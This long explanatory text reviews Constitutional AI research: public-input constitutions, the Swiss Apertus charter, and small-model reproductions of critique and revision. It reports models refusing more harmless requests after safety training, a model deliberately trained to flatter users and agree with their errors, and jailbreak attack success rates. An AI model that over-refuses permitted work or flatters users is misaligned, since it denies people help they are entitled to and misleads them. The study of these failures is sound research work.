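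To choose among these, the team used a measure called group-aware consensus (GAC). Polis places each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that people who vote alike are close together, and a clustering algorithm then divides the map into opinion groups. The score of a statement $s$ is

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

where $G$ is the set of groups and $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ votes "agree". Because the formula multiplies the groups' figures instead of averaging them, one reluctant group can sink a statement. In this case there were two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (Those add up to more than the 1,002 reported participants.)

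Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. The statement would miss the cut-off of 0.723 even though, with groups of the real sizes, about 79% of all participants would agree with it. To get in, a statement needs about 85% agreement in both groups, or at least 72.3% in one if the other is unanimous.

The team chose the cut-off to match the length of the constitution that Anthropic was using for its Claude models, rather than basing it on a theory of how much agreement a constitution needs. Anthropic's training procedure worked with a constitution of that length, and a much shorter or longer one might have caused trouble. Two researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, and the team took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This made the cut-off 0.723. The median score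 of all the statements was 0.70, so a little under half of them were included.

Three researchers then merged similar statements by hand, and the team rewrote the results as instructions for a judge model. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

### What the two models showed

Anthropic trained one model on this Public constitution and another on its own, which the researchers call the Standard constitution. Both went through the 2022 pipeline with the same data, settings and random seeds, so only the principles differed. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The Public one put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and more than half of its principles described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

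The team also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial Anthropic model of the same size, mainly to check that the training had worked:

| Test | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

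The Elo scores come from 500 live comparisons for each pair of models. In the abstract, Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent on helpfulness and harmlessness. In the results they describe the 22-point gap in harmlessness as just statistically significant. It is a small gap, which means that people would pick the Standard model's reply about 53% of the time. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text discusses harmlessness.)

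The main result in favour of the Public model is that it showed less social bias than the Standard model in all nine categories of BBQ, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. BBQ is a standard test that uses questions without the information needed to answer them to check whether a model fills the gap with a stereotype.

The experiment can't show that public participation caused the lower bias scores. There was only one model per constitution, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs. The Public model was also less biased than Claude Instant in only six of the nine categories, which is some reason for caution. More importantly, the experiment compared two texts, and a constitution written by Anthropic's staff with the same emphasis on impartiality might have produced the same improvement. An impartial model may also do well on BBQ simply because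 it is more willing to say that it can't tell.

Other results also show signs of such caution. OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The Public model resembled every political group two to three percentage points less than the Standard model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. So a model trained on the public's principles matched the public's opinions less well, which makes sense if people wanted a neutral chatbot.

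The Public model was less evasive on factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the scientific consensus is that the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. Such examples are consistent with the models' constitutions, but two of the researchers had written prompts specifically to bring out differences.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of whether the models follow their constitutions. When they gave the Public model one of its own principles, it tended to agree, but a model can endorse a principle without acting on it. Kyrychenko and colleagues noted in 2025 that no one had yet investigated how closely a CAI model follows any specific principle. Their own small model followed positively worded principles worst, and most of the Public constitution's principles are worded positively.

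The researchers also chose which seed statements to write, what to moderate out, where to cut the list, which statements to merge, and how to reword them. They tried to limit their own influence by having several people merge statements independently and by changing the wording as little as possible. This guards against one person's bias but not against a bias they all share. The format also meant that participants never saw examples of how a principle would change a model's answers, that every accepted principle counted equally, and that the model had to resolve conflicts between principles by itself.

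Agreement was still high. The team measured polarisation as one minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed, so 0 means unanimity and 1 means an even split. The median was 0.25, which is the score of a statement that, for example, 85% agree with, 10% disagree with and 5% pass on. Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of public input could transcend partisan divides, but they acknowledge that people may agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it. For example, people who all want an unbiased chatbot may disagree about which of its answers are biased.

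### What outsiders can repeat

The team released the anonymised statements and votes, along with the notebook it used to build the constitution, and printed both constitutions in the paper. A researcher can recompute the opinion groups and consensus scores on a laptop, then see how the constitution changes with a different cut-off or number of groups. The votes would also support analyses that Huang and colleagues did not do, such as which statements people most often passed on. Other people can also redo the hand-merging and compare their list with the original.

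Without Anthropic's starting model, outsiders cannot reproduce the two models or check the bias result on them. They could instead train a small open model on each constitution, ideally several times with different random seeds, and see whether the difference in bias reappears. They could also add a third constitution, written by researchers to stress impartiality and accessibility, which would help separate the effect of the content from the effect of asking the public. Neither experiment requires new survey data.

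Huang and colleagues warn that principles from US adults are unlikely to reflect anyone else's, so a group that wants to consult a different public has to run its own consultation. They advise spending more on education and discussion if the participants have had little contact with AI.

### Legitimacy and majority rule

Legal scholars focused more on whether a public constitution gives anyone the right to shape a model than on whether it improves the model. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024), a law professor at Peking University, argues that AI systems increasingly exercise authority over people, for example by moderating speech or allocating public resources, and that such authority needs legitimacy. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in its sociological sense, which requires people to believe that whoever holds power is exercising it rightfully.

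Abiri identifies two obstacles. The first is opacity. A published constitution helps because people can read and criticise the general rules, but it doesn't explain why a model made a particular decision. The second is the lack of a political community. A national constitution gets its authority from citizens who see themselves as its authors, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution on its own and addressed it to humanity in general. He compares this to Facebook's Oversight Board, which resembles a court but applies a company's rules. In his view, using the word "constitution" is partly an attempt to gain the trust people associate with it.

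His remedy is a public constitution for each jurisdiction, which developers would have to use in training every frontier model deployed there. It would be drafted in what constitutional scholars call an hourglass shape. The public first learns about the subject and then contributes ideas through hearings and online consultations. A small group of experts and representatives then writes the text in private, where they can bargain and compromise. Finally, the text returns to the public for ratification, perhaps by referendum.

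The Anthropic project covers roughly the first half of the hourglass. It gathered ideas widely, though it selected people who already knew about the subject instead of teaching those who didn't. Researchers drafted the constitution without any representatives of the participants. The 1,002 participants voted on individual statements before anyone had merged or reworded them, but they did not ratify the finished constitution. A university could add that step cheaply, using the published text and a new survey.

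Abiri also proposes AI courts. Someone who thought a lending model had discriminated against them could bring a case, and the court would decide whether the model had violated the constitution. Its rulings would accumulate as precedents, which developers would use as examples when training later models. He accepts that courts can't order constant retraining of models already in use, since that would be too expensive. A successful case would therefore mostly help users of later models.

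Requiring a US company to train on a given set of values might count as compelled speech under the First Amendment, although Abiri notes that, on a rival reading, the state may act to enrich public debate. Global companies may also refuse to build a model for every country, especially small ones. Abiri leaves both problems open and presents the scheme as a thought experiment that assumes CAI does what its developers claim. If training only loosely connects a model's behaviour to its written principles, a referendum on those principles gives voters much less control than it appears to.

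A separate objection applies even if the training works perfectly. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, points out that Collective Constitutional AI is a kind of majority rule, which binds people who disagree with the outcome.

Group-aware consensus partly answers this, as it is stricter than a majority vote. In the example above, half of the smaller group was enough to block a statement that 79% of participants supported. But it protects only minorities that the clustering algorithm identifies as a group. If 5% of people strongly object to a statement and are spread evenly across both groups, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and is included. The formula also only lets a minority block statements. A demand that matters a great deal to the smaller group but splits the larger one is left out, as it would be if the groups were reversed. The model's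 behaviour then depends on whatever it learned elsewhere in training, which isn't neutral either.

Another reply is that somebody has to decide, and when a company writes its own constitution, far fewer people have a say in rules that bind everyone. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a procedure they consider fair. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, in which nobody had to use the resulting model, but a weaker defence of Abiri's scheme. People who dislike one company's chatbot can try another, but if every frontier model in a country has to follow the same constitution, dissenters can't avoid it by switching, though they could complain to the courts he proposes.

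### The Swiss charter

Apertus is the most substantial academic model with a constitution meant for a particular public. The Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS released it in September 2025 in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, together with the training data and code. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes how the team wrote the Swiss AI Charter, surveyed people about it and used it.

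The team wrote eleven articles, a little over two pages long, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and multilingualism. It consulted the public only afterwards, asking 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article, and computed the results from the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Excluding neutral answers, the team reports average agreement of 97.3%, although its figures for the eleven articles average 96.4%. Including neutral answers, 90.8% of responses were in favour. The least popular article, on not giving licensed professional advice, had 92.6% agreement.

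The team concludes that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The survey shows that these residents didn't object to it, but articles on clear writing, verified facts and preventing harm would probably be popular in any country. Respondents couldn't propose anything or choose between competing versions. Asked to rank the articles by importance, they put knowledge and sound reasoning far above the rest, and collective decision-making, one of the most recognisably Swiss articles, among the lowest. In Abiri's terms, the survey resembles a small ratification of a text the public didn't help write.

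The charter affected training only on controversial prompts, those with moral, political or cultural content. The team scored answers to all other prompts with an existing preference model. For the controversial ones, it used Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the judge. It gave the judge the full charter and asked it to rate each answer from 1 to 9 without explanation. Each answer's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, if the judge put 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8, the answer got 7.1. The judge then compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them more precisely.

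The training algorithm, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), works on stored answers as DPO does, but it can use a score for a single answer instead of a pair. The model first writes ten reference answers to each prompt. The reward $R_q(x,y)$ for an answer is the share of those ten that score no higher than it does. With $h(x,y)$ again standing for the answer's log-ratio, the loss for one answer is

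$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \big(R_q(x,y) - \beta \log Z_q - \beta\, h(x,y)\big)^2, \qquad Z_q = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

The rescaling factor $Z_q$ has a simple formula, unlike its counterpart in DPO, because ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt. After an adjustment for answer length, the team's $\beta$ averaged about 0.03, which makes $\beta \log Z_q$ about 0.89. Training therefore raises an answer's probability only if the answer ranks above about nine-tenths of the reference answers. The target log-ratio is 3.5 for a top-ranked answer, or about 33 times its original probability, and −3.2 for an answer with a reward of 0.8, or about one twenty-fourth of its original probability.

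The charter therefore ranks answers only against the model's own attempts. If all ten reference answers score 2 out of 9, an answer that scores 3 gets the full reward.

### Measuring the charter's effect

The second generation of Apertus has a benchmark for alignment with the charter, which the Anthropic project lacked for its constitutions. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report benchmark scores after each stage of training. They also moved the charter into a short final stage of its own.

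In this stage the model answers a prompt, and a judge, Qwen3.6-27B, compares the answer with the charter and writes advice on how to bring the answer closer to it. The researchers add the advice to the prompt and have the model recalculate the probability of each word in its original answer. This raises the probability of words that fit the advice and lowers the probability of words that conflict with it. They then train the model to produce the adjusted probabilities without seeing the advice. The stage used 8,354 prompts about safety and values and took two hours on 128 processors.

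On the 8-billion-parameter model, the charter score rose from 56.8 to 66.7, but this is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. The previous stage, ordinary preference training with a judge that scored only helpfulness, had raised the score more than twice as much, from 34.3 to 56.8, without using the charter. A large part of what the benchmark measures must therefore be general answer quality, which is unsurprising because the charter's first article asks for clear, accurate and useful responses. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, also rose by 10 points during the charter stage.

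However, the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 44.6% to 41.4%, and its use of tools got worse. It also refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones much more often over the alignment stages. Xu and colleagues left the charter stage out of the 70-billion-parameter release because it seemed to damage mathematical ability. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in how the two stages had split text into tokens. With that fixed, the stage raised the larger model's charter score by only 2.4%.

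They also tried having the model criticise its own answers, which is closer to the 2022 method. This version followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4% for the outside judge, but its mathematics score fell by about 3%, so they kept the outside judge.

Outside groups can check much of this because the Swiss team released the 8-billion-parameter model from immediately before the charter stage, the finished model, and the training code. Anyone could run both models on a test built from a different constitution. If the scores rose by as much, the charter's specific content would account for little of the improvement.

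### Who gets to revise it

The Apertus team announced in 2025 that it planned to open the charter to institutions, communities and other members of the public for revision. The 2026 models still use the charter published with the first generation.

Other projects give the public an earlier role. *Thomson* (2026) is the technical report on a "sovereign" model, one intended not to depend on a foreign company's decisions. The model's developers rejected commercial constitutions because companies can change them at will. They instead used one from the Public AI constitutional project, which anyone can contribute to and debate. They describe alignment with this constitution as an aspiration and do not claim that the model fully adheres to it. The people who choose to debate an AI constitution are also unlikely to be typical of the public, a problem that Anthropic's sampling avoided.

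An "agree" vote on Polis may mean that the voter wants a chatbot to behave this way towards them, or that it should behave this way towards everyone. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) separates the two. The researchers showed 51 people two algorithm-generated constitutions and asked which they would prefer personally and which they would prefer for governing AI across the US population. Another 50 people answered similar questions about six individual principles. The preference about governing AI is the relevant one for a constitution that binds other people, since someone might enjoy blunt answers without wanting to impose them on the whole country.

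*Living constitutions* (2026), by researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, borrows from the legal theory that a constitution's meaning should develop over time. It suggests keeping commitments to human rights and democratic values relatively fixed, while leaving practical provisions open to repeated public revision. Each provision would be marked as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that readers could see which ones lack agreement.

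Votes like those from Polis could help assign the labels. A statement that one group supports and another rejects is contested, and one on which most people pass is probably underdetermined. Both kinds score low on group-aware consensus, so Anthropic's procedure dropped them. As a result, the Public constitution does not record what people disagreed about.

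## Reproducing self-critique and revision on small open models

Once a group has its principles, it can move on to critique and revision, the easiest part of the training to reproduce. But a small model may not be able to find the faults in its own answers, and its revisions may not be clean enough to train on.

### What the critique added in 2022

Bai and colleagues tested whether a model could skip the critique and revise its answer directly. They compared revisions written with and without a critique by models of several sizes, scoring them all with the same 52-billion-parameter preference model. Small models generally wrote less harmful revisions after a critique. For large models the difference was barely noticeable, though revisions written after a critique always scored slightly better.

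The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques weren't very good, either. Some of those the researchers sampled were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or exaggerated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Perhaps the instruction to remove harmful content is enough for a large model, while a small one benefits from writing about the problem first. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques in their main experiments because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it uncover subtler harms.

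This is a fairly weak reason for university groups to keep the critique. The researchers scored the revisions but not models trained on them, and they cautioned that preference-model scores become less reliable at the high end. Their small models had also gone through Anthropic's helpfulness training, so an open model of the same size might behave differently.

### A recipe anyone could run

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) was the first widely shared version for open models, and it came with code, data and trained models. The team had Mistral 7B Instruct answer about 42,600 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, then criticise and revise its answers under Anthropic's published principles. Mistral 7B Instruct was a fair substitute for Anthropic's helpful-only model because it followed instructions well and seemed to have few guardrails.

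The principles alone did not reliably produce usable text. Revisions could open with a phrase like "sure, here is a revised response", which a model trained on them would learn to repeat. The team added worked examples to the prompt, writing new ones because Anthropic's came from a very different model. Some critiques still failed to identify answers that broke the principles. The team warned that small models in particular need worked examples, carefully written standing instructions or cleaning up of the output afterwards.

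Half of the data went into SFT, and the other half became preference pairs for DPO, with the revised answer preferred over the original. Unlike Anthropic's second stage, this needs no judge, which saves a model call for every pair. But it assumes that the revision is better, which is false if the critique missed the problem and the revision kept it.

The team trained the Mistral 7B base model on the revisions together with UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary assistant conversations. It measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions and their follow-ups from 1 to 10. The score was about 6.25 without revisions and 6.38 with 15% of them. (The post gives this share as 32,000 examples, apparently a slip, since 15% of the 21,300 revisions set aside for SFT is about 3,200.) The gain probably came from imitating Mistral 7B Instruct, which was already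 a strong assistant.

The safety test used only ten harmful prompts, all from outside the training data. The CAI model avoided harmful content on all ten, while a baseline trained without the revisions did so on five. With a well-known jailbreak added, the CAI model avoided harmful content on five prompts and the baseline on one. The CAI model scored the same with SFT alone as with SFT followed by DPO, but ten prompts are too few to rule out a benefit from DPO. A model that fails on one prompt in ten would still pass all ten about 35% of the time.

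The team also reworded two of the principles to ask for sarcasm and humour, and the resulting models learned to refuse harmful requests with jokes. A model evidently picks up the style of its revisions readily, presumably including features the researchers did not want.

Other people soon built on the recipe. Moodley and Kapros (2025), in *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, describe a course project on alternative constitutions that was feasible in one month, at four to five hours a week, only because the code and data already existed. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its harmful prompts and its method of building preference pairs from Hugging Face. Shared data makes such projects easier to compare, but any fault in Hugging Face's version can also appear in all of them.

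### Missed harms and added warnings

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested critique and revision alone, with no training afterwards, on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and R1-Llama. R1-Llama is a version of Llama 3.1 that learned to reason in writing by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The researchers first removed the models' refusals so that existing safety training would not hide the effect of the critique.

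Each model answered 90 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with 15 from each of six categories. It then criticised and rewrote each answer. The two Llama-based models improved much more than Gemma and Qwen, and R1-Llama's revisions contained no harmful content in several categories.

Most of Gemma's and Qwen's failures occurred in the critique, which did not identify the answer as harmful. Some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer, which could make the revision more dangerous than the original. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but failed at the revision, adding warnings while leaving the harmful content in place. R1-Llama occasionally failed in both ways.

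If a model's critique misses the harm, the remedy is a better critic, or at least a more specific critique prompt. If the critique identifies the harm but the revision keeps it, the revision prompt needs to be clearer. Chacón Menke and Tan had already done some of this. Their critique prompt listed the kinds of harm to look for, and their revision prompt asked for a polite refusal with reasons if the request itself was harmful. The revision step therefore gave models another chance to catch harm that their critiques had missed, but Gemma and Qwen often failed to catch it there too.

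The researchers conclude that CAI may work better on some model architectures than on others. Their own control tests suggest another explanation, which is that removing the refusals damaged the models to very different degrees:

| Test, before and after removing refusals | Llama 3.1 | R1-Llama | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an action is wrong | 60.2 → 59.4 | 56.8 → 56.2 | 73.7 → 71.8 | 73.7 → 53.7 |
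| Recognising illegal activities | 86.0 → 83.8 | 77.8 → 77.4 | 88.6 → 81.3 | 89.8 → 82.1 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | 54.0 → 52.8 | 51.7 → 51.2 | 54.9 → 48.8 | 55.9 → 46.3 |

Guessing would score about 50% on the first test, so Qwen lost nearly all of its ability. Chacón Menke and Tan found that it almost always answered "no" when they asked whether something was wrong, although it could still pick out harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. A model in that state is bound to write poor critiques. The original Qwen had scored higher than either Llama model on the first test, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well an undamaged Qwen would criticise itself. The two successful models also share a base model, so the case for an effect of architecture rests on a single family.

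R1-Llama did better than Llama 3.1, and the researchers credit its written reasoning. That would fit the 2022 result, in which small models gained from writing a critique first. But the two models also differ in other ways in their training, and with only 15 prompts per category, a few lucky answers would noticeably change the results.

### The whole pipeline on Llama 3-8B

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025), at Stanford University, ran both stages of CAI on Llama 3-8B to test whether the model could learn to give better answers unprompted, which is harder than writing them when prompted. Zhang first trained the model to follow instructions using answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4. The model then critiqued and revised its answers to harmful questions from Anthropic's data, which produced about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

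For the second stage the new model answered each question twice, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer. It could not decide on about 3% of the pairs, which Zhang dropped. Training on about 5,000 pairs with DPO produced the final model. Zhang compared it with the model from before CAI:

| Test | Before CAI | After CAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
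| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The attack success rate comes from HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, although Zhang attributes it to MT-Bench in the abstract. The rate fell by 29 percentage points, or about 41% of its original value, which is substantial for so little training data, but the model still gave harmful answers to two requests in five.

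More than four-fifths of the lost helpfulness was in the second turn, where the model answers a follow-up question. Zhang attributes the loss to the safer model declining some toxic questions, but that can't account for much of it, because MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding, and refusals would presumably hurt the first turn as well. The training data may be a better explanation. Zhang paired single questions with single answers, so the model had no practice with follow-ups. Zhang also doesn't describe mixing in any ordinary requests, which both Anthropic and Hugging Face did to keep their models helpful.

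The final model also ended some of its answers in a loop of farewells, in which it offered further help, wished the user a great day, added a smiley and began again. Zhang calls this model collapse, a term researchers generally use for models that degenerate when they train on text from earlier models, often over several generations, whereas this model went through only one round of self-written revisions. The repeated farewells might explain part of the poor second-turn score, since the model reads its first answer before writing the second.

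Zhang attributed the loop to the first-stage revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis, and suggested that the model learned the repetition and applied it to whole sentences. This explanation is plausible, given how easily Hugging Face's models picked up sarcasm, but Zhang did not retrain the model without the emojis to confirm it. The paper also does not give the share of answers that ended in a loop.

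### "An emergent property"

Zhang concludes more broadly from this that self-improvement, like reasoning and mathematical ability, is an emergent property, meaning one that small models lack and larger ones acquire. On this view, an 8-billion-parameter model writes revisions too poor to learn from, a problem Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model did not have.

Showing that an ability emerges with size requires varying the size and keeping everything else the same, as Kundu and colleagues did with their five preference models. Zhang trained only one size, and the large model in the comparison, Anthropic's, also differed in almost everything else, including its helpfulness training, the ordinary requests in its data and the worked examples in its prompts. Hugging Face's model was slightly smaller than Zhang's, yet its MT-Bench score went up. That team had used worked examples and warned that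 small models need them or a clean-up, so preparation may explain the difference.

There was also only one training run, and results can vary a great deal between runs. *Constitutional AI from Base Models*, a blog post about experiments on the even smaller Llama 3.2 3B, reports eight runs that differed only in their random seed and reduced attack success by anything from 4% to 71%. After several bug fixes, the average attack success rate in ten more runs only fell from 88.75% to 87.92%. These runs used only 42 preference pairs, so they are weak evidence about CAI itself, but anyone who had stopped after one of the first eight could have reported anything from almost no effect to a large one.

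The third gap is that Zhang did not test the model between the two stages, only before CAI and after both. The emojis came from the first stage, but without scores for the first-stage model, we can't tell whether it was already looping or whether DPO made a mild problem severe. DPO can exaggerate a style. Hugging Face found its sarcastic model overtrained and too snarky after DPO, and recommended the SFT version. The second stage was also not really self-improvement, since a much stronger model chose the preferred responses.

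Other evidence counts against a sharp threshold. In tests by Delage and colleagues, Mistral 7B gave far fewer harmful answers after Anthropic's revision procedure. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) covers four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters whose safety training the researchers had first undone. Repeated rounds of self-improvement with automated supervision made the models 41.2% safer on a set of attacks while preserving their helpfulness. This method differs from critique and revision, so the result does not directly refute Zhang, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that 8 billion parameters are too few for a model to improve itself.

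*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, makes the more modest and better-supported claim that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model it criticises, especially in small models. A better critic or cleaner data could offset this gradual weakness. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites Zhang's Llama 3-8B experiment as showing that synthetic data can make smaller models collapse, but does not mention that this happened in a single run.

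### Cleaning the revisions

If the emojis caused the collapse, removing them should prevent it. *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang's 2026 course project at Stanford, tried this. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, deleted repeated sentences, strings of farewells, emojis, stray foreign characters and unfinished final sentences from the revisions. It was not allowed to add anything or to change how far an answer complied with the request, because that would have changed what the model being trained learned about safety.

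Zhang cleaned the revisions before SFT, but the model could still write repetitive answers afterward, and DPO might reinforce the repetition. Zhang therefore also used GPT-4o-mini to clean both answers in every preference pair before GPT-4o compared them.

Both training stages ran smoothly. The SFT loss fell from about 2.06 to 1.73. During DPO, the share of pairs on which the model favoured the preferred answer more strongly than its frozen copy did rose from 32% to 68%. The low starting figure is probably an artefact, because the model and its copy start out identical and standard software counts the resulting ties as misses. The model's word choices stayed about as varied as before, which suggests that it was not collapsing into a few phrases.

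Zhang concludes from these curves that the cleaning worked. They are weak evidence, because they measure how the model scores text it is given, and the farewells appeared when it was writing freely. A model can assign sensible probabilities to finished answers and still get stuck in a loop when writing its own. The earlier run ended in a collapsed model, even though Zhang notes that the healthy portion of its curves matches the new ones.

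The repair is unproven because Zhang prepared a proper test but did not run it. The test uses the MT-Bench questions, a set of harmful requests and several measures of repetition. One measure checks directly for the farewell loop by calculating the share of answers whose last sentence, or last four words, appeared earlier in the same answer. Zhang calls running these tests the immediate next step.

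Even good scores would leave some doubt about their cause, because Zhang did not train a new model on uncleaned data for comparison, and the new preference set had 9,844 training pairs, about twice as many as in 2025. Zhang also planned a comparison with simple rule-based cleaning but did not run it. That comparison matters for cost and for independence from OpenAI, since a short script can delete emojis and duplicate sentences without a language model. Zhang has released the cleaned datasets and both trained models, so other groups could run the missing tests without repeating the training.

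### Newer models

A good deal of academic work still uses models from 2023. *Beyond Preferences*, published in January 2026, includes critique, revision and SFT on the first version of Mistral 7B. The researchers had each critique end in a list of required changes and told the model to revise its answer using only that critique. This ties the revision much more closely to the critique than in 2022, when a wrong critique often didn't harm the revision. They also asked the model for a safe answer from the start, which leaves less to correct.

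Self-critique still has blind spots on newer models. *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*, a 2026 blog post with published code, describes a test on Qwen3-8B. The author trained the model to flatter users and agree with their mistakes, then had it critique and revise 50 of its own answers under principles against such sycophancy. Revision improved four of the 25 answers to users who had stated something factually wrong, and made none worse. Of the 25 answers to users who wanted an opinion on a piece of work, none improved and two got worse. The model's critiques flagged sycophancy in 60% of these opinion cases, while a much larger model found it in 12%.

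The author's explanation is that a model can check a claim about lychees against what it knows, but has nothing to check its opinion of a poem against. The same may apply to harm, since instructions for a crime are easier to recognise than a subtly manipulative reply. The author gave up on self-critique and had a 72-billion-parameter model write the critiques and revisions instead.

The author then used the same 2,683 revisions in two ways, which bears on the stages that Zhang did not separate. SFT on the revisions alone lowered a sycophancy score from 0.447 to 0.348, still worse than the original Qwen3-8B's 0.256. DPO, with the revision as the preferred answer and the sycophantic original as the rejected one, lowered it to 0.166. Hugging Face builds its pairs the same way. The contrast with the bad answer seems to have mattered a lot here, but these were single runs, and DPO had four times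 as many training steps. The revisions were also longer than the originals, so the author concedes that some of the gain may reflect a preference for length.

Larger open models can write their own revisions. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained models on different constitutions to compare the characters that result. For the old Mistral 7B they brought in an outside critic with 405 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-35B, a 2026 model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word, and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large from 2024 did all the work themselves, over three rounds of critique and revision. The researchers then used SFT only. The following shares of HarmBench requests got a harmful answer:

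| Model | No constitution | "Virtuous" constitution | "Subordinate" constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 11.1% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| Mistral Large | 35.0% | 14.0% | 20.7% |

The models in the first column of results trained only on ordinary requests. On Mistral Large, self-revision under the virtuous constitution more than halved the harmful answers. On Qwen3.5, the difference was about five requests out of 280, which could easily be chance. The subordinate constitution, which stresses obedience to people, left Qwen3.5 more willing to help with harmful requests than no constitution did. Replacing the virtuous constitution's ten articles with one-line instructions to be virtuous gave almost the same result on Qwen3.5 (9.4%).

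The Qwen models also completed long conversations with a simulated user, which a model stuck repeating farewells could hardly have done. So training on self-written revisions does not always cause the collapse that Zhang saw. It is still unknown whether a current 8-billion-parameter model would avoid it too, because neither of these two models is small in total size and nobody has repeated Zhang's experiment on a newer model of the same size.

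Newer models are often already too safe for the method to show much effect. Featherless AI's *qwen3 4b cai sft*, a page for a downloadable model, describes a reproduction of the first stage on Qwen3-4B with about 4,800 self-written revisions. The safety score stayed around its maximum of 1.0, so the revisions had nothing to improve. The share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 32.7% to 43.1%.

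Starting from a base model doesn't necessarily avoid this. When Del Pinal and colleagues trained Mistral 7B only to be helpful, it gave harmful answers to about 95% of HarmBench requests. Qwen3.5 did so for only 11%, even though the researchers had started from its base version and removed safety-related material from the helpful examples. This is probably because newer base models have already been trained on many refusals by other assistants. A group repeating the first stage of CAI on a recent model should therefore check how often the model's initial answers are harmful before generating thousands of critiques.

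## Starting from a base model without human-feedback training

Critique and revision requires a model that already follows instructions. Anthropic trained its own using human comparisons, while most university groups have used an existing one. *Beyond Preferences*, like Hugging Face, uses Mistral 7B Instruct, which Mistral AI had already trained to follow instructions. Two academic projects instead started with a base model and had it write its own training data based on written principles, an approach known as self-alignment.

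### Principles before the answer

*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called Self-Align. The researchers were from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and a joint IBM and MIT laboratory. They started from LLaMA-65b, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, and named the finished assistant Dromedary.

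In the first stage, the base model wrote questions. Sun and colleagues showed it some of 175 tasks that other researchers had written by hand, and it continued the list. To get harder questions, they also listed 20 types that a model is likely to get wrong, such as questions that need real-time information or legal expertise. The model proposed topics for each type and then wrote questions about them. This produced 267,597 general prompts and 99,121 harder ones. Sun and colleagues call the second set "red-teaming", but their 20 seed questions are mild compared with Anthropic's. They include the chemical formula of water, how to celebrate a wedding and who will win the 2028 presidential election.

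In the second stage, the model answers these questions with 16 principles and five worked examples in its prompt. Only a few of the principles concern harm; most concern quality, such as reasoning carefully or admitting ignorance. In each worked example, the assistant writes a short "internal thought" before it replies. When a user asks who is president of the US in 2025, the assistant notes in its thought that its knowledge ends in 2021 and names the principles on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge, which it then follows in its reply. A base model continues the pattern in its prompt, so given a new question, it writes a thought, picks some principles and answers.

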